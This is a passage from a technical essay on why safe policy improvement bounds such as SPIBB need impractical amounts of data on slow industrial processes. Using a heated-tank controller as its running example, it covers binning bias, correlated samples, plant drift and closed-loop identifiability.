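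The logarithm comes from limiting the chance that any estimate is badly wrong. The distance between two distributions is twice their largest disagreement about the probability of any set of next states, and |S| states can form 2^|S| sets. For each set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error that would make the distance ε or more to exp(−Nε²/2). Adding up these chances over all the sets gives the factor 2^|S|, and adding over all the pairs gives |S|·|A|. The extra 2 leaves room for errors in the rewards, which Petrik and colleagues assumed they knew. Setting the total equal to δ gives

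ε = √( (2/N) · ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) )

The other factors convert ε into a loss of return. An error of ε in the transition probabilities can change the expected value of the next state by up to ε·Vmax, and this can happen at every step of a horizon of 1/(1 − γ). The proof allows twice this accumulated error for each of the two policies, the new one and the incumbent, so the total is 4ε·Vmax/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to ζ and solving for N gives the factor of 32, which is 4² times the 2 inside the square root. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that half the allowance for each policy would be enough, which would reduce the 32 to 8.

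If ζ is a fixed fraction of Vmax, the threshold grows with the square of the horizon. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the constants are large.

### Vacuous even on a 25-square grid

Laroche and colleagues tested the methods on a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, where the incumbent scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The 2016 bound was trivial there. Two rival methods never passed the safety test. One, the robust method, returned the incumbent whenever the log had fewer than 50,000 runs. The other subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions. In theory, the penalty for an action with N examples should be about 100/√N, so even an action with 10,000 examples would lose 1 point, the largest reward available. The setting that worked was 0.003/√N, about 33,000 times smaller. An importance-sampling method did best with its confidence level set to 10%.

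SPIBB worked well on the grid with thresholds such as 20 visits per state-action pair. However, for δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, which is half the gap between the incumbent and the best policy, the formula gives a threshold of about 33 million. A threshold of 20 corresponds to a tolerance of about 128, while returns on this task lie between 0 and 1.

Wienhöft and colleagues also set the threshold by hand, because the theoretical values for reasonable ζ and δ remain infeasible even after their improvements. Galesloot and colleagues use thresholds between 3 and 7. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues found that the bounds for provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data to become useful in practice.

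A threshold set by hand is still useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes learned catastrophic policies on the grid because it relied on actions with only one or two examples, and a threshold of 20 prevents that. But the threshold no longer has any connection with δ. The evidence that 20 is safe comes from repeating the experiment 100,000 times in a simulator and looking at the worst results. A plant engineer has only one log and one plant, and so can't check whether 20 is safe there.

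### The same formula in years of plant data

In a plant with 100,000 states, the factor 2^|S| accounts for more than 99.9% of the logarithm. Wienhöft and colleagues remove it by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the tank move to bin 1? If not, did it move to bin 2? Each question has only two possible answers, so 2² replaces 2^|S|. The questions add artificial states, but there are at most |S|²·|A| states in total. Substituting both numbers into the old logarithm gives

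N∧ = 32 · Vmax² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) · ln( 8·|S|²·|A|² / δ )

The threshold now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. The artificial states appear only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change. (Engelen and colleagues print this formula with ζ in place of ζ², but the derivation gives the square.)

The table gives the results of both formulas for a plant with one sample a minute, ten bins per measurement, a horizon of 240 steps, δ = 0.05 and ζ equal to 1% of Vmax. The years show how long a single pair would take to reach the threshold if the plant spent every minute in it.

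| Measurements and valve settings | Visits per pair, 2019 formula | Visits per pair, 2023 formula | Years, 2019 formula | Years, 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 measurement, 5 settings | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 510,000 | 450,000 |
| 3 measurements, 10 settings | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 25 million | 820,000 |
| 5 measurements, 10 settings | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 billion | 1.1 million |

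The improvement is about 2,000-fold for five measurements but negligible for one. Most of the remaining requirement comes from the horizon and the tolerance. Holding the loss to 1% over 240 steps requires estimating each pair's transition probabilities to within a total error of about 0.00001. Sampling less often would reduce the number of steps in the horizon but also leave fewer samples.

Relaxing the tolerance ζ from 1% to 100% of Vmax reduces the 450,000 years for one measurement to 45. But the tank's rewards are never positive, so its returns span a range of only Vmax, and at that tolerance the guarantee excludes nothing. Wienhöft and colleagues also use the beta distribution to derive a tighter version of their bound, which has to be solved numerically. For one measurement, it would reduce the 450,000 years to roughly 320,000.

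Engelen and colleagues also reduce the requirement by pooling counts from state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities, for example when a component fails equally often in several configurations. The engineer needs to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values. A second technique uses the known possible transitions to discard, without any data, actions that an optimal policy would never take. They report that the techniques improve data efficiency by several orders of magnitude on benchmarks.

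Petrik and colleagues give a similar example with a battery that buys and sells electricity. The physics of charging is well known, so they need to estimate only the transitions between ten price levels, instead of those for 1,000 state-action pairs. In a plant, pooling would help the log fill more pairs, but it could not improve on the figures in the table, which are already calculated as if every minute counted towards the same pair.

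### A deterministic incumbent leaves nothing to count

The years in the table assume that the log contains the action in question. If the incumbent always chooses the same valve setting in a given state, every other setting has a count of zero. SPIBB marks these settings as uncertain and copies the incumbent's probability of taking them, which is also zero. The incumbent's own setting therefore keeps a probability of 1, whether or not its count reaches the threshold. The same happens in every state, so the algorithm returns the incumbent.

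Reducing N∧ to 1 changes nothing, because a count of zero is still less than 1. The variant that can reduce probabilities but not increase them makes no difference either. The robust method of Petrik and colleagues has a similar problem. Its error limit for an untried action is 2, the largest possible distance, so the set of plausible plants includes one in which a slight change to the steam valve sends the tank straight to its hottest bin.

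This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because their incumbents behave very differently from plant controllers. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the incumbent had some chance of taking every action in every state. Galesloot and colleagues built their incumbents by mixing a sensible policy with uniformly random actions, which made up half the mixture in three benchmarks and 95% in the fourth.

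Pooling can give an untried action a count if we assume something about the action's effect. In the tank, opening the valve one unit further for a minute has the same effect on the next temperature as starting 0.0042 degrees warmer. An engineer who knew this could use data from slightly warmer minutes as evidence about the wider valve opening. But this equivalence depends on how strongly the valve acts on the temperature, which is what the engineer needed to estimate from the log.

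### What binning does to the tank

Bins can also make a deterministic incumbent look random. Suppose the temperature bins are one degree wide and the valve bins are 0.5 units wide. In the bin from 0 to 1 degree above the setpoint, the gain-1 incumbent closes the valve by less than 0.5 units when the temperature is in the lower half of the bin, and by more than 0.5 units when it is in the upper half. The binned log therefore contains two different actions for the same binned state.

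If the temperatures are spread evenly over the bin, the minutes with the valve less closed start at an average of 0.25 degrees and end at 0.248. The minutes with the valve more closed start at 0.75 and end at 0.744. A model that represents temperature only by its bin attributes the whole 0.496-degree difference in final temperature to the valve, which implies that closing the steam valve heats the tank. Closing it by another half unit for one minute actually lowers the temperature by 0.002 degrees, so the estimate has the wrong sign and is about 240 times too large.

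In the transition counts, the error appears as a higher chance of moving to the next hotter bin when the valve is more closed. An algorithm that used these counts could try to cool the tank by opening the steam valve. More data would only strengthen the false evidence, and the counts for both actions would eventually exceed any threshold. The SPIBB guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the recorded state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Binning breaks that assumption whenever the controller's action depends on where in the bin the temperature lies.

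Matching the valve settings to the temperature bins avoids the false comparison, but then each bin has only one setting and the algorithm returns the existing controller. Narrower temperature bins reduce the bias but leave less data in each. With five measurements, halving the width of every bin raises the 2023 threshold only slightly but spreads the same record over 32 times as many states. A valid guarantee for a binned plant would also need a limit on how much the plant's behaviour can vary within a bin, and counts do not provide that limit.

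### Replacing exact counts with similarity

Laroche and colleagues also tried SPIBB with a neural network on a simulated helicopter that has continuous position and velocity. Since exact states almost never repeat, they used a pseudo-count, which gives partial credit for nearby states:

Ñ(s, a) = Σ max(0, 1 − distance(s, s_i)), summed over logged steps i with action a

With a threshold of 8 or more, the worst 10% of training runs performed better on average than the incumbent. Without a threshold, the network did worse than the incumbent even when averaged over all training runs. This is encouraging evidence that the rule works as a heuristic in a simulator with nine possible actions and an incumbent that randomised its choices.

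A pseudo-count, however, treats two half-similar observations as one exact observation without allowing for how differently the plant may behave in the two states, so it lacks the statistical meaning of a real count. It also depends on the units. A sample half a degree Celsius away counts as 0.5, but as only 0.1 if the historian records Fahrenheit. The formula still requires actions to match exactly, so an untried valve setting has a pseudo-count of zero. Extending the similarity to actions would produce a positive count, but only by assuming that the plant responds alike to the tried and untried settings. Gaussian processes make such smoothness assumptions explicit.

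Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the all-or-nothing threshold with an error budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε, summed over actions a

Here e(s, a) is proportional to 1/√N(s, a), so the policy can change more where there are more data. When the count is zero, the error is infinite and the budget allows no change, so a deterministic incumbent again stays as it was. The paper states that it has no theoretical guarantee when a neural network or other approximation replaces exact counts.

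For finite problems, too, Scholl and colleagues showed that the original algorithms were not provably safe as claimed, and they developed corrected versions that are. The main difficulty is an assumption that the expected error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the present error, which Wienhöft and colleagues say rarely holds. With a horizon of 240, the assumption allows the error to grow by at most 0.4% per step. Suppose the tank's log has ten equal temperature bins covering three standard deviations either side of the setpoint, with one valve setting in each. From either of the two central bins, which have the most data, the expected error grows by about 1.4% in a minute because the tank sometimes moves to a bin with fewer samples. The assumption therefore fails where the incumbent controller spends most of its time.

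### Unknown incumbents and unsafe states

SPIBB needs the incumbent's action probabilities, which nobody has written down for a human operator. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the guarantees to probabilities estimated from the log, but only for finite problems. An action's estimated probability in a state is the fraction of times it was taken there. If a state never occurs in the log, the version that Galesloot and colleagues use gives every action the same probability. On a plant, this would mean choosing valve positions at random in the conditions that the incumbent had avoided. An engineer would have to substitute a known safe action in those states.

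Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which removes actions that might lead to an unsafe state. They calculate an interval for each transition probability from the log and assume the worst values within those intervals. The shield allows an action only if, in this worst case, the controller can still reach a target state with high enough probability without first entering an unsafe one. The resulting safety guarantee is separate from the improvement bound and holds for finite problems in which the engineer can list the unsafe states and knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are.

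In their experiments, shielding helped most when data were scarce. On a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, roughly as many as the five-measurement plant, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. The threshold N∧ was 3 in this experiment.

The shield also changes the baseline for improvement. If it rejects one of the incumbent's actions, it divides that action's probability equally among the allowed actions. The algorithm then guarantees improvement over this modified incumbent, which may never have run the plant. The modified incumbent can perform worse than the original, so a candidate could satisfy the guarantee and still be worse than the original.

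### A guarantee without counts

*Deep SPI* (2025) avoids counts by learning a compressed representation of the state and a model of how it changes. Its improvement guarantee can therefore extend to continuous states, unlike those of SPIBB and its count-based variants. The tolerance ζ depends on the model's errors in predicting transitions and rewards, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence that these errors are small.

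The theorem also requires the new policy to stay close to the one that produced the data, with the limit on the change, C, between 1 and 1/γ. With a horizon of 240 steps, 1/γ is 1.0042, so each update can change the policy only slightly. *Deep SPI* is an online method, so it collects new data with the updated policy before making the next change. A plant would have to run a long series of slightly different controllers to get from the existing one to a substantially better one.

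## Slow processes: long horizons and few independent observations

The heated tank responds slowly, which weakens both families of bounds. Its temperature changes so little in a minute that each row of the log nearly repeats the previous one. A valve move also keeps affecting the temperature for hours, so the horizon is hundreds of one-minute steps long.

### What a year of minute data is worth

Under the incumbent controller, the tank follows y(t+1) = φ·y(t) + e(t), with φ = 0.99168. Temperatures k minutes apart have a correlation of φ^k, which is still 0.61 after one hour and 0.37 after two. The closed-loop time constant is two hours, half the open-loop value, because the controller speeds up the response.

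If N readings with variance s² were independent, their average would have a variance of s²/N. When they are correlated, each pair of readings adds its covariance. There are N − k pairs that are k minutes apart, and each counts twice, so

Var(ȳ) = (s²/N) · [ 1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/N)·φ^k ], summed over k from 1 to N − 1

In a long record, φ^k dies away before k/N matters. The sum is then a geometric series equal to φ/(1 − φ), and the whole bracket becomes (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The effective sample size, the number of independent readings that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

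N_eff = N · (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

*A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) gives the general formula for any pattern of correlation, and *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (2008) gives this version. For the tank, a year of minute data is equivalent to about 2,200 independent readings. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) approximates this number as N/(2τ), where τ is the time constant in samples. This is one independent reading every two closed-loop time constants, or every four hours for the tank. Recording every second would not help, because N and τ would both rise by a factor of 60.

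*Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (Zhou, Li and Zhang, 2025) proves a similar limit for estimating the dynamics of a continuous-time linear system. The error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the running time, however many readings one takes. The proof compares two systems whose dynamics differ by an amount proportional to 1/√T. The evidence that distinguishes them builds up at a limited rate, regardless of when the readings occur.

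The tank's reward depends on the squared error, whose autocorrelation decays faster than that of the error itself. If the disturbances are Gaussian, squared errors k minutes apart have a correlation of φ^(2k), so φ² replaces φ in the formula. The number of observations is then divided by (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²), which is about 120 for the tank, so the year of data is equivalent to about 4,400 independent observations. The same factor appears in *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) for products of two correlated series. It is 9.53 when φ is 0.9 and 19.51 when φ is 0.95.

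A variance estimated from n independent Gaussian values has a relative standard error of √(2/n), here 2.1%. Multiplying by 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence gives a margin of 3.5% for the incumbent, which ran for the whole year. The gain-2 candidate would reduce the mean squared error by a third, well outside this margin, but a 3% reduction from retuning would fall within it. Even if the engineer ran the retuned controller for another year and compared the two records directly, the margin on the difference would be about 5%.

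### Feeding raw rows to a bound

The bounds of Thomas and colleagues assume independent returns. If an engineer computes a 95% limit on the incumbent's performance by treating all 525,600 squared errors as independent, the margin is 0.3% instead of 3.5%, and the limit is wrong about 44% of the time instead of 5%. Unlike a loose bound, this limit fails more often than its stated rate, and extra rows make it worse. With one-second data, it would be wrong 49% of the time.

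Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, give a version of Hoeffding's inequality that is valid for Markov chains. It divides the number of samples by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), where λ measures how slowly the effect of the starting state fades. For the tank, λ equals φ, so the divisor is about 240. If rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this raises the 95% margin for a year of data from 0.0017 to 0.026. With the reward cut off at three standard deviations of temperature, the incumbent's average squared error is about 0.11 on that scale, so the valid margin is nearly a quarter of the error itself.

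Fan and colleagues show that no smaller divisor would work for every process, using the example of a process that keeps its present state with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one. They also show that no finite divisor is enough for such a process if the averaged quantity is Gaussian and therefore unbounded. Using a finite divisor for the tank therefore depends on the cut-off that keeps its reward bounded.

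Grouping the data into shifts removes most of the problem. Squared errors lose most of their correlation in about an hour, which is short compared with an eight-hour shift, so the year's 1,095 shifts carry about as much information as 960 independent ones. Sliding an eight-hour window along the record one minute at a time would produce over half a million overlapping runs but add almost no new information.

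Count-based bounds are affected less directly. In a process that really has finitely many states, each visit to a state-action pair gives a fresh draw of the next state, even when visits are consecutive. This no longer holds when the states are bins of a continuous measurement. A temperature near the top of its bin tends to stay there for several minutes, so consecutive visits partly repeat the same observation, and the count N(s, a) overstates the evidence.

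An engineer who corrects for correlation must also estimate it. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) ignores negative estimated correlations, which are often noise, and shrinks the estimated sample size further for safety. The paper calls this shrinkage a heuristic, not a confidence bound, and gives no general certificate without a valid calibration. For the tank, one year of data is enough to estimate 1 − φ to about 2%, so the correction is reliable. A real plant also has slower influences, such as the weather, and a year of data with only one winter is too short to estimate the correlation they cause reliably.

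### Choosing the control interval

The horizon of a control problem is a physical length of time, but the bounds measure it in steps. To keep the physical length fixed when the step length δt changes, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, use a discount factor of γ^δt per step, where γ is the discount factor for one unit of time. This per-step factor approaches 1 as the steps get shorter. If it stayed the same instead, increasing the sampling rate would shorten the controller's horizon in physical time.

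For count-based methods, doubling the sampling rate doubles the years of data needed. The number of visits required by the 2023 formula of Wienhöft and colleagues grows with the square of the number of steps in the horizon. Doubling the rate doubles the number of steps and so quadruples the visits required, but it only doubles the number of samples per year.

The table uses the smallest earlier example (one measurement, five valve settings and a tolerance of 1% of Vmax) and keeps the horizon at four hours. The last column shows what the gain-2 controller would achieve if it held the valve still between moves, compared with the incumbent moving every minute.

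| Time between moves | Steps in horizon | Discount factor | Years of data for one pair | Mean squared error at gain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14,400 | 0.99993 | 27 million | 33% lower |
| 1 minute | 240 | 0.9958 | 450,000 | 33% lower |
| 10 minutes | 24 | 0.958 | 45,000 | 31% lower |
| 1 hour | 4 | 0.75 | 7,500 | 16% lower |
| 4 hours | 1 | 0 | 1,900 | 280% higher |

(Raising the one-minute factor to the power 60 gives 0.78 for hourly moves instead of 0.75, and 9,600 years instead of 7,500.)

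Hourly moves reduce the requirement 60-fold but lose half of the candidate's advantage. A slug of cold feed that arrives just after a move cools the tank for most of an hour before the controller can respond. Tallec and colleagues note that faster reactions should, in principle, only improve performance. With moves every four hours, a gain of 2 overcorrects so much that the mean squared error is nearly four times the incumbent's.

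Loosening the tolerance to 10% of Vmax would reduce the data required from 7,500 years to 75. But the incumbent's average squared error is only about 11% of Vmax, so the candidate's could be nearly twice as large and still be within tolerance.

Moving the valve hourly instead of every minute helps mostly because the bound allows for the worst possible error at every step, and there are fewer steps. The data do not become more informative. If the temperature has a standard deviation of one degree, opening the valve one unit further for a minute has an effect about a thirtieth the size of that minute's random disturbance. Over an hour, the effect is about a quarter the size of the disturbance, but the hourly record has one-sixtieth as many observations. If the valve varied independently of the temperature, the minute and hourly records would determine its effect about equally well.

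Small effects cause trouble for learning algorithms. Tallec and colleagues prove that the value of choosing one action over another shrinks in proportion to the time step, so approximation errors can easily reverse the ranking of actions. In their experiments, two standard deep-learning methods collapsed when the steps were short. In *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation*, Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues (2022) find that a fixed data budget has a best time step, because coarse steps increase the approximation error while fine ones increase the statistical error. For a plant, though, the limit is years of operation, since extra rows are easy to record.

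An hourly analysis also needs hours in which the valve stayed still, and the log has none because the incumbent moved the valve every minute. Hourly decisions make more sense for a supervisory controller, because the PID loops below it can still respond to disturbances between decisions. But if operators left the setpoint alone all year, the log has only one supervisory action, and every alternative has a count of zero.

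### Why waiting for more data does not help

More years of records help only if the plant stays the same, but fouling, ageing catalysts, new feeds and retuned loops all change it. Suppose fouling raises the existing controller's mean squared error by 5% a year. An average over the last W years is then about 2.5·W% below the present value, while the sampling margin shrinks as 3.5%/√W. The sum of the two is smallest, at about 6%, with nine months of data, and rises to about 12% with four years.

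Bogojeski, Sauer and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting Industrial Aging Processes with Machine Learning Methods*, document drift of this kind in a large reactor at the chemical company BASF. Coke builds up on the catalyst and increases the pressure drop across the reactor, so operators burn it off every 4 to 7 days. Some residue remains each time, and they must replace the whole catalyst bed every 6 to 24 months. Seven years of records covered 375 burn-off cycles but only three batches of catalyst.

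Bogojeski and colleagues trained five forecasting models on the first two batches and tested them on the third. A feed-forward neural network explained 98% of the variance in the pressure drop on the old batches and 50% on the new one. A kernel method fell from 79% to below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. A linear model hardly changed, but it explained only about half the variance even on the old batches. A recurrent network did best on the new batch, at 59%. Some of the decline was ordinary overfitting, but the researchers also attribute it to differences between the catalyst beds.

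The forecasts were still considered accurate enough to improve maintenance schedules, but they were not meant to certify a controller. An improvement bound would also have to hold for the next batch of catalyst, and seven years of hourly data contain only three observations of how batches differ.

Online businesses can deal with drift by using only recent data. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. The tank produces only about six independent temperature readings a day, which is too few to rely on recent data alone. Another option is adaptive control. Bloor and colleagues describe a system by Zhang and Li that keeps updating the parameters of a model predictive controller as the plant changes, for example when its catalyst deactivates. These updates may well improve performance, but they also change the controller,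 so a certificate for one month's version does not automatically cover the next month's.

### Learning without mixing

A serious objection to this pessimism about correlated data is that slow linear systems can be easier to learn than fast ones, as *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) showed. Older theory predicted larger errors for systems that are slow to forget their starting point, a process called mixing. According to *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024), the naive approach multiplies the squared error by about 1/(1 − φ) for a simple system, which would be 120 for the tank.

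To see why this is too pessimistic, estimate φ by least squares, regressing each temperature on the one before. The error of the estimate is

φ̂ − φ = Σ y(t)·e(t) / Σ y(t)²

Successive temperatures are highly correlated, but each disturbance e(t) is new, so every row contributes fresh evidence. In a slow system, disturbances also accumulate and make y large compared with e. The typical size of y² is σ²/(1 − φ²), where σ² is now the variance of e, and the standard error is therefore

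SE(φ̂) = √( (1 − φ²)/N )

For the tank this is 0.00018, about an eighth of what it would be if each temperature were unrelated to the last. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at this rate with high probability, up to constants and a logarithmic term, and that no other estimator can do substantially better.

*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea well beyond linear systems. The usual method divides the record into nearly independent blocks and in effect counts each block as one sample. The paper shows that for many problems with squared-error loss, slow mixing affects only how long the record must be before the better rate applies. For the tank, a year is more than 4,000 closed-loop time constants, so the required length is easy to reach.

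What least squares estimates so well is the coefficient for predicting the next minute's temperature under the incumbent. The incumbent's long-run performance depends on how far that coefficient is from 1, because the variance of the temperature is σ²/(1 − φ²). Dividing the standard error by 1 − φ gives

SE(φ̂)/(1 − φ) = √( (1 + φ)/((1 − φ)·N) ) = 1/√N_eff

The relative error again depends on the effective sample size, and it is 2.1%. Calculating the mean squared error from the fitted model is therefore no more precise than averaging the squared errors directly, and the margin is still 3.5%. This is consistent with the theory of Ziemann and colleagues. Averaging is a regression with only a constant term, and its residuals stay correlated from minute to minute, so the variance in the theory's bound includes that correlation.

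The result also depends on each minute's disturbance being independent of earlier ones. If a slug of cold feed takes ten minutes to pass through the tank, e(t) is correlated with y(t), and least squares gives a biased estimate of φ no matter how long the record is.

An accurate φ also does not determine how the candidate would perform. Under the incumbent, φ = a − b, but under the candidate the coefficient would be a − 2b, so the engineer also needs to know b, the effect of the valve. Simchowitz and colleagues cover systems with inputs, but their error bound for that case assumes white-noise inputs, which vary independently of the state. When b is unknown, the bound tightens as every combination of temperature and valve position varies more. In the tank's log, the valve position u is always −y, so the combination y + u is always zero and the bound is infinite.

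More recent methods account for feedback by adding an excitation signal. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) draws this signal from a user-designed distribution. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) learns from a single closed-loop record without knowing the controller, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. It uses the injected excitation to separate the effect of the input from that of the disturbances. The amount of data it needs depends on the strength of that excitation, and the tank's incumbent controller injected none.

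## Why data recorded under feedback may fit several different plants

The log determines the tank's closed-loop coefficient, a − b, very precisely. Predicting the gain-2 candidate's performance also requires b, the effect of the valve, but the log contains no information that separates b from a, the tank's own dynamics.

### Two tanks with the same log

The log depends on a and b only through a − b·k, where k is the incumbent controller's gain. Adding any number g to b and k·g to a leaves a − b·k unchanged, so the new pair fits the log equally well. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, make this point with the same kind of first-order loop and note that knowing the controller's gain does not help. If k is known to be 1, for example, the log determines only a − b, which leaves one equation for two unknowns.

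Every row of the table describes a plant that would have produced the tank's log. The first row is the true tank.

| b | a | Time constant without control | Eventual effect of opening the valve one unit | Mean squared error at gain 2, compared with gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00416 | 0.99584 | 240 min | 1 degree warmer | 33% lower |
| 0.00208 | 0.99376 | 160 min | 0.33 degrees warmer | 20% lower |
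| 0 | 0.99168 | 120 min | none | unchanged |
| −0.00416 | 0.98752 | 80 min | 0.33 degrees cooler | doubled |
| −0.00832 | 0.98336 | 60 min | 0.5 degrees cooler | grows without limit |

Plant A is the true tank, and plant B is the plant with b = −0.00416. Opening the steam valve cools plant B, so the incumbent always pushes its temperature the wrong way. The temperature stays under control anyway because plant B recovers quickly by itself. The incumbent shortens plant A's time constant from 240 minutes to 120 and lengthens plant B's from 80 minutes to 120. With the same disturbances and starting temperature, the historian would record identical numbers for both plants.

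The candidate would lower the closed-loop coefficient to 0.98752 on plant A, reducing the temperature variance by a third, but raise it to 0.99584 on plant B, doubling the variance. If the loss on plant B exceeds ζ, this pair of plants makes a bound impossible. Their logs are statistically identical, so a procedure that may approve the candidate at most a fraction δ of the time on plant B can approve it no more often on plant A, where approval would be right.

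With δ = 0.05, a valid procedure misses the improvement at least 95% of the time, no matter how long the log is. Ignoring the log and approving one candidate in twenty at random would do at least as well.

Raising the tolerance ζ does not make the bound hold. If the reward is cut off at three standard deviations of temperature, the candidate's long-run loss on plant B is about 10% of the range of possible returns. A ζ above 10% would cover that loss, but the log also fits plants with a more negative b. When b is below −0.00832, the candidate makes the temperature run away, and the loss approaches 89% of the range.

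We can exclude plant B because we know that steam heats tanks, and knowledge of this kind can sometimes support a guarantee without identifying the whole plant. In a milder example, *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that data from a heat exchanger held at a constant setpoint cannot identify its full model, but can identify its heat transfer coefficient if the other physical constants are known. In both cases the extra information comes from physics and not from the log. The sign of a valve's net effect is less obvious in some plants than in a heated tank, because other control loops can reverse it.

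### Excitation, informative data and identifiability

Excitation is variation in the process input that is rich enough to show how the process responds. Engineers grade it by order. A signal is persistently exciting of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero, unless all the weights are zero. Equivalently, the signal has power at n or more distinct frequencies, counting a positive frequency and its negative separately. A nonzero constant has order 1, a sine wave has order 2, and white noise has every order.

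The amount of excitation a model needs depends on how many coefficients it has. The standard example is the ARX model, a linear regression of the present output on na past outputs and nb past inputs:

y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + … + a_na·y(t−na) + b₁·u(t−1) + … + b_nb·u(t−nb) + e(t)

The tank is an ARX model with na = nb = 1. In open loop, the data determine all its coefficients if and only if the input is persistently exciting of order nb.

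By this measure the tank's valve provides more than enough excitation, because it moves every minute and its signal has power at every frequency and is persistently exciting of every order. If a random number generator had produced moves with the same size and frequency content, a year of data would have given b with a standard error of about 4% of its value. The actual moves give no information about b because each one is exactly the temperature with its sign reversed.

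Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, in *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*, separate two requirements that are easy to run together. Identifiability is a property of the model's formula, which must give different predictors for different parameter values. Informativeness is a property of the data. A data set is informative about a set of models if any two models whose predictions agree throughout the data are in fact the same model. For the tank, the predictions of two models differ by

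(a − a′)·y(t) + (b − b′)·u(t) = [(a − a′) − (b − b′)]·y(t)

where the right-hand side uses u = −y. The bracket is zero for plants A and B. The formula is identifiable, because a·y + b·u would distinguish the two plants if y and u varied separately, but the data are not informative.

The older literature used "identifiability" for both requirements together. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers, 2016) describes how the term changed from definitions in the 1970s, which required estimates to converge to the true system, to current ones, which require only that each parameter value have its own predictor. For an improvement bound, closed-loop identifiability must meet both requirements, meaning that data recorded under feedback must single out one plant among those considered.

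### What would tell the two tanks apart

The proof that no bound can work applies only when the valve position is a fixed multiple of the current temperature throughout the log. Real loops depart from this in several ways, and each departure gives some information about b. The table shows how much information a year of data would give if the temperature had a standard deviation of one degree and the disturbances were independent from minute to minute.

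| Departure from u = −y | Standard error of b, relative to its true value |
|---|---|
| Setpoint alternates every few days between 0.5 degrees above and below its usual value | 9% |
| Gain is 1 for half the year and 2 for the other half | 10% |
| Gain is 1 for half the year and 1.2 for the other half | 44% |
| Valve reaches its limits when the temperature is 2 degrees off | 44% |
| Valve takes one extra minute to act | 33% |
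| Valve takes ten extra minutes to act | 11% |

When the setpoint r changes, the control law is u = k·(r − y), so u + k·y equals k·r instead of zero. The setpoint then moves the valve for reasons unrelated to the disturbances. How often setpoints change in real archives is an empirical question.

Gustavsson and colleagues mention switching between two gains as a remedy for the first-order example. It works because each gain gives its own equation. If the closed-loop coefficient is φ₁ at gain k₁ and φ₂ at gain k₂, then b = (φ₁ − φ₂)/(k₂ − k₁). This assumes that the plant was the same in both periods. If someone raised the gain from 1 to 1.2 at midsummer, and the tank's own time constant lengthened from 240 to 300 minutes at the same time, the two changes would cancel and the valve would appear to have no effect.

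Valve limits make the controller nonlinear. When the temperature is more than two degrees from the setpoint, the valve stays at its limit while the temperature keeps moving, so u is no longer proportional to y. This helps separate the valve's effect from the tank's own behavior only if the tank is known to be linear. For any fixed rule u = g(y), the log is equally consistent with a plant whose valve has no effect and whose temperature follows a·y + b·g(y) by itself. To rule out such a plant, an engineer would have to be sure that the tank's heat losses do not change slope at the same temperatures as the controller's output.

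Wang, Thornhill and Huang (2005), in *Closed-loop identification with a quantizer*, deliberately introduce a nonlinearity by rounding the measurement coarsely before it reaches the controller, and use the rounding error as excitation. Coarser rounding gives stronger excitation, but in one simulation the rounding error became significantly correlated with the disturbance once the rounding steps exceeded about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the underlying noise.

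Delay helps because the valve's effect then depends on an older temperature. With one extra minute of delay, the loop follows y(t+1) = a·y(t) − b·y(t−1) + e(t), so a and b are coefficients of different variables. A longer delay puts more time between the two temperatures and makes the estimate more precise.

Recording the disturbances does not help by itself. If the historian also logged the feed temperature, the regression would have a third variable, but the valve position would still equal −y, so b would still be undetermined.

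### How complex the controller has to be

A controller with memory can also make the data informative, because its output depends on past temperatures as well as the present one. Suppose the controller calculates each valve position from the present error, the last nx errors and its own last ny outputs. A proportional controller has nx = ny = 0, a PI controller (proportional and integral) has nx = ny = 1, and a PID controller has nx = 2 and ny = 1. For an ARX model under constant setpoint, the data are informative if and only if

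max(nx − na, ny − nb) ≥ 0

If this condition fails, the setpoint must be persistently exciting of order at least

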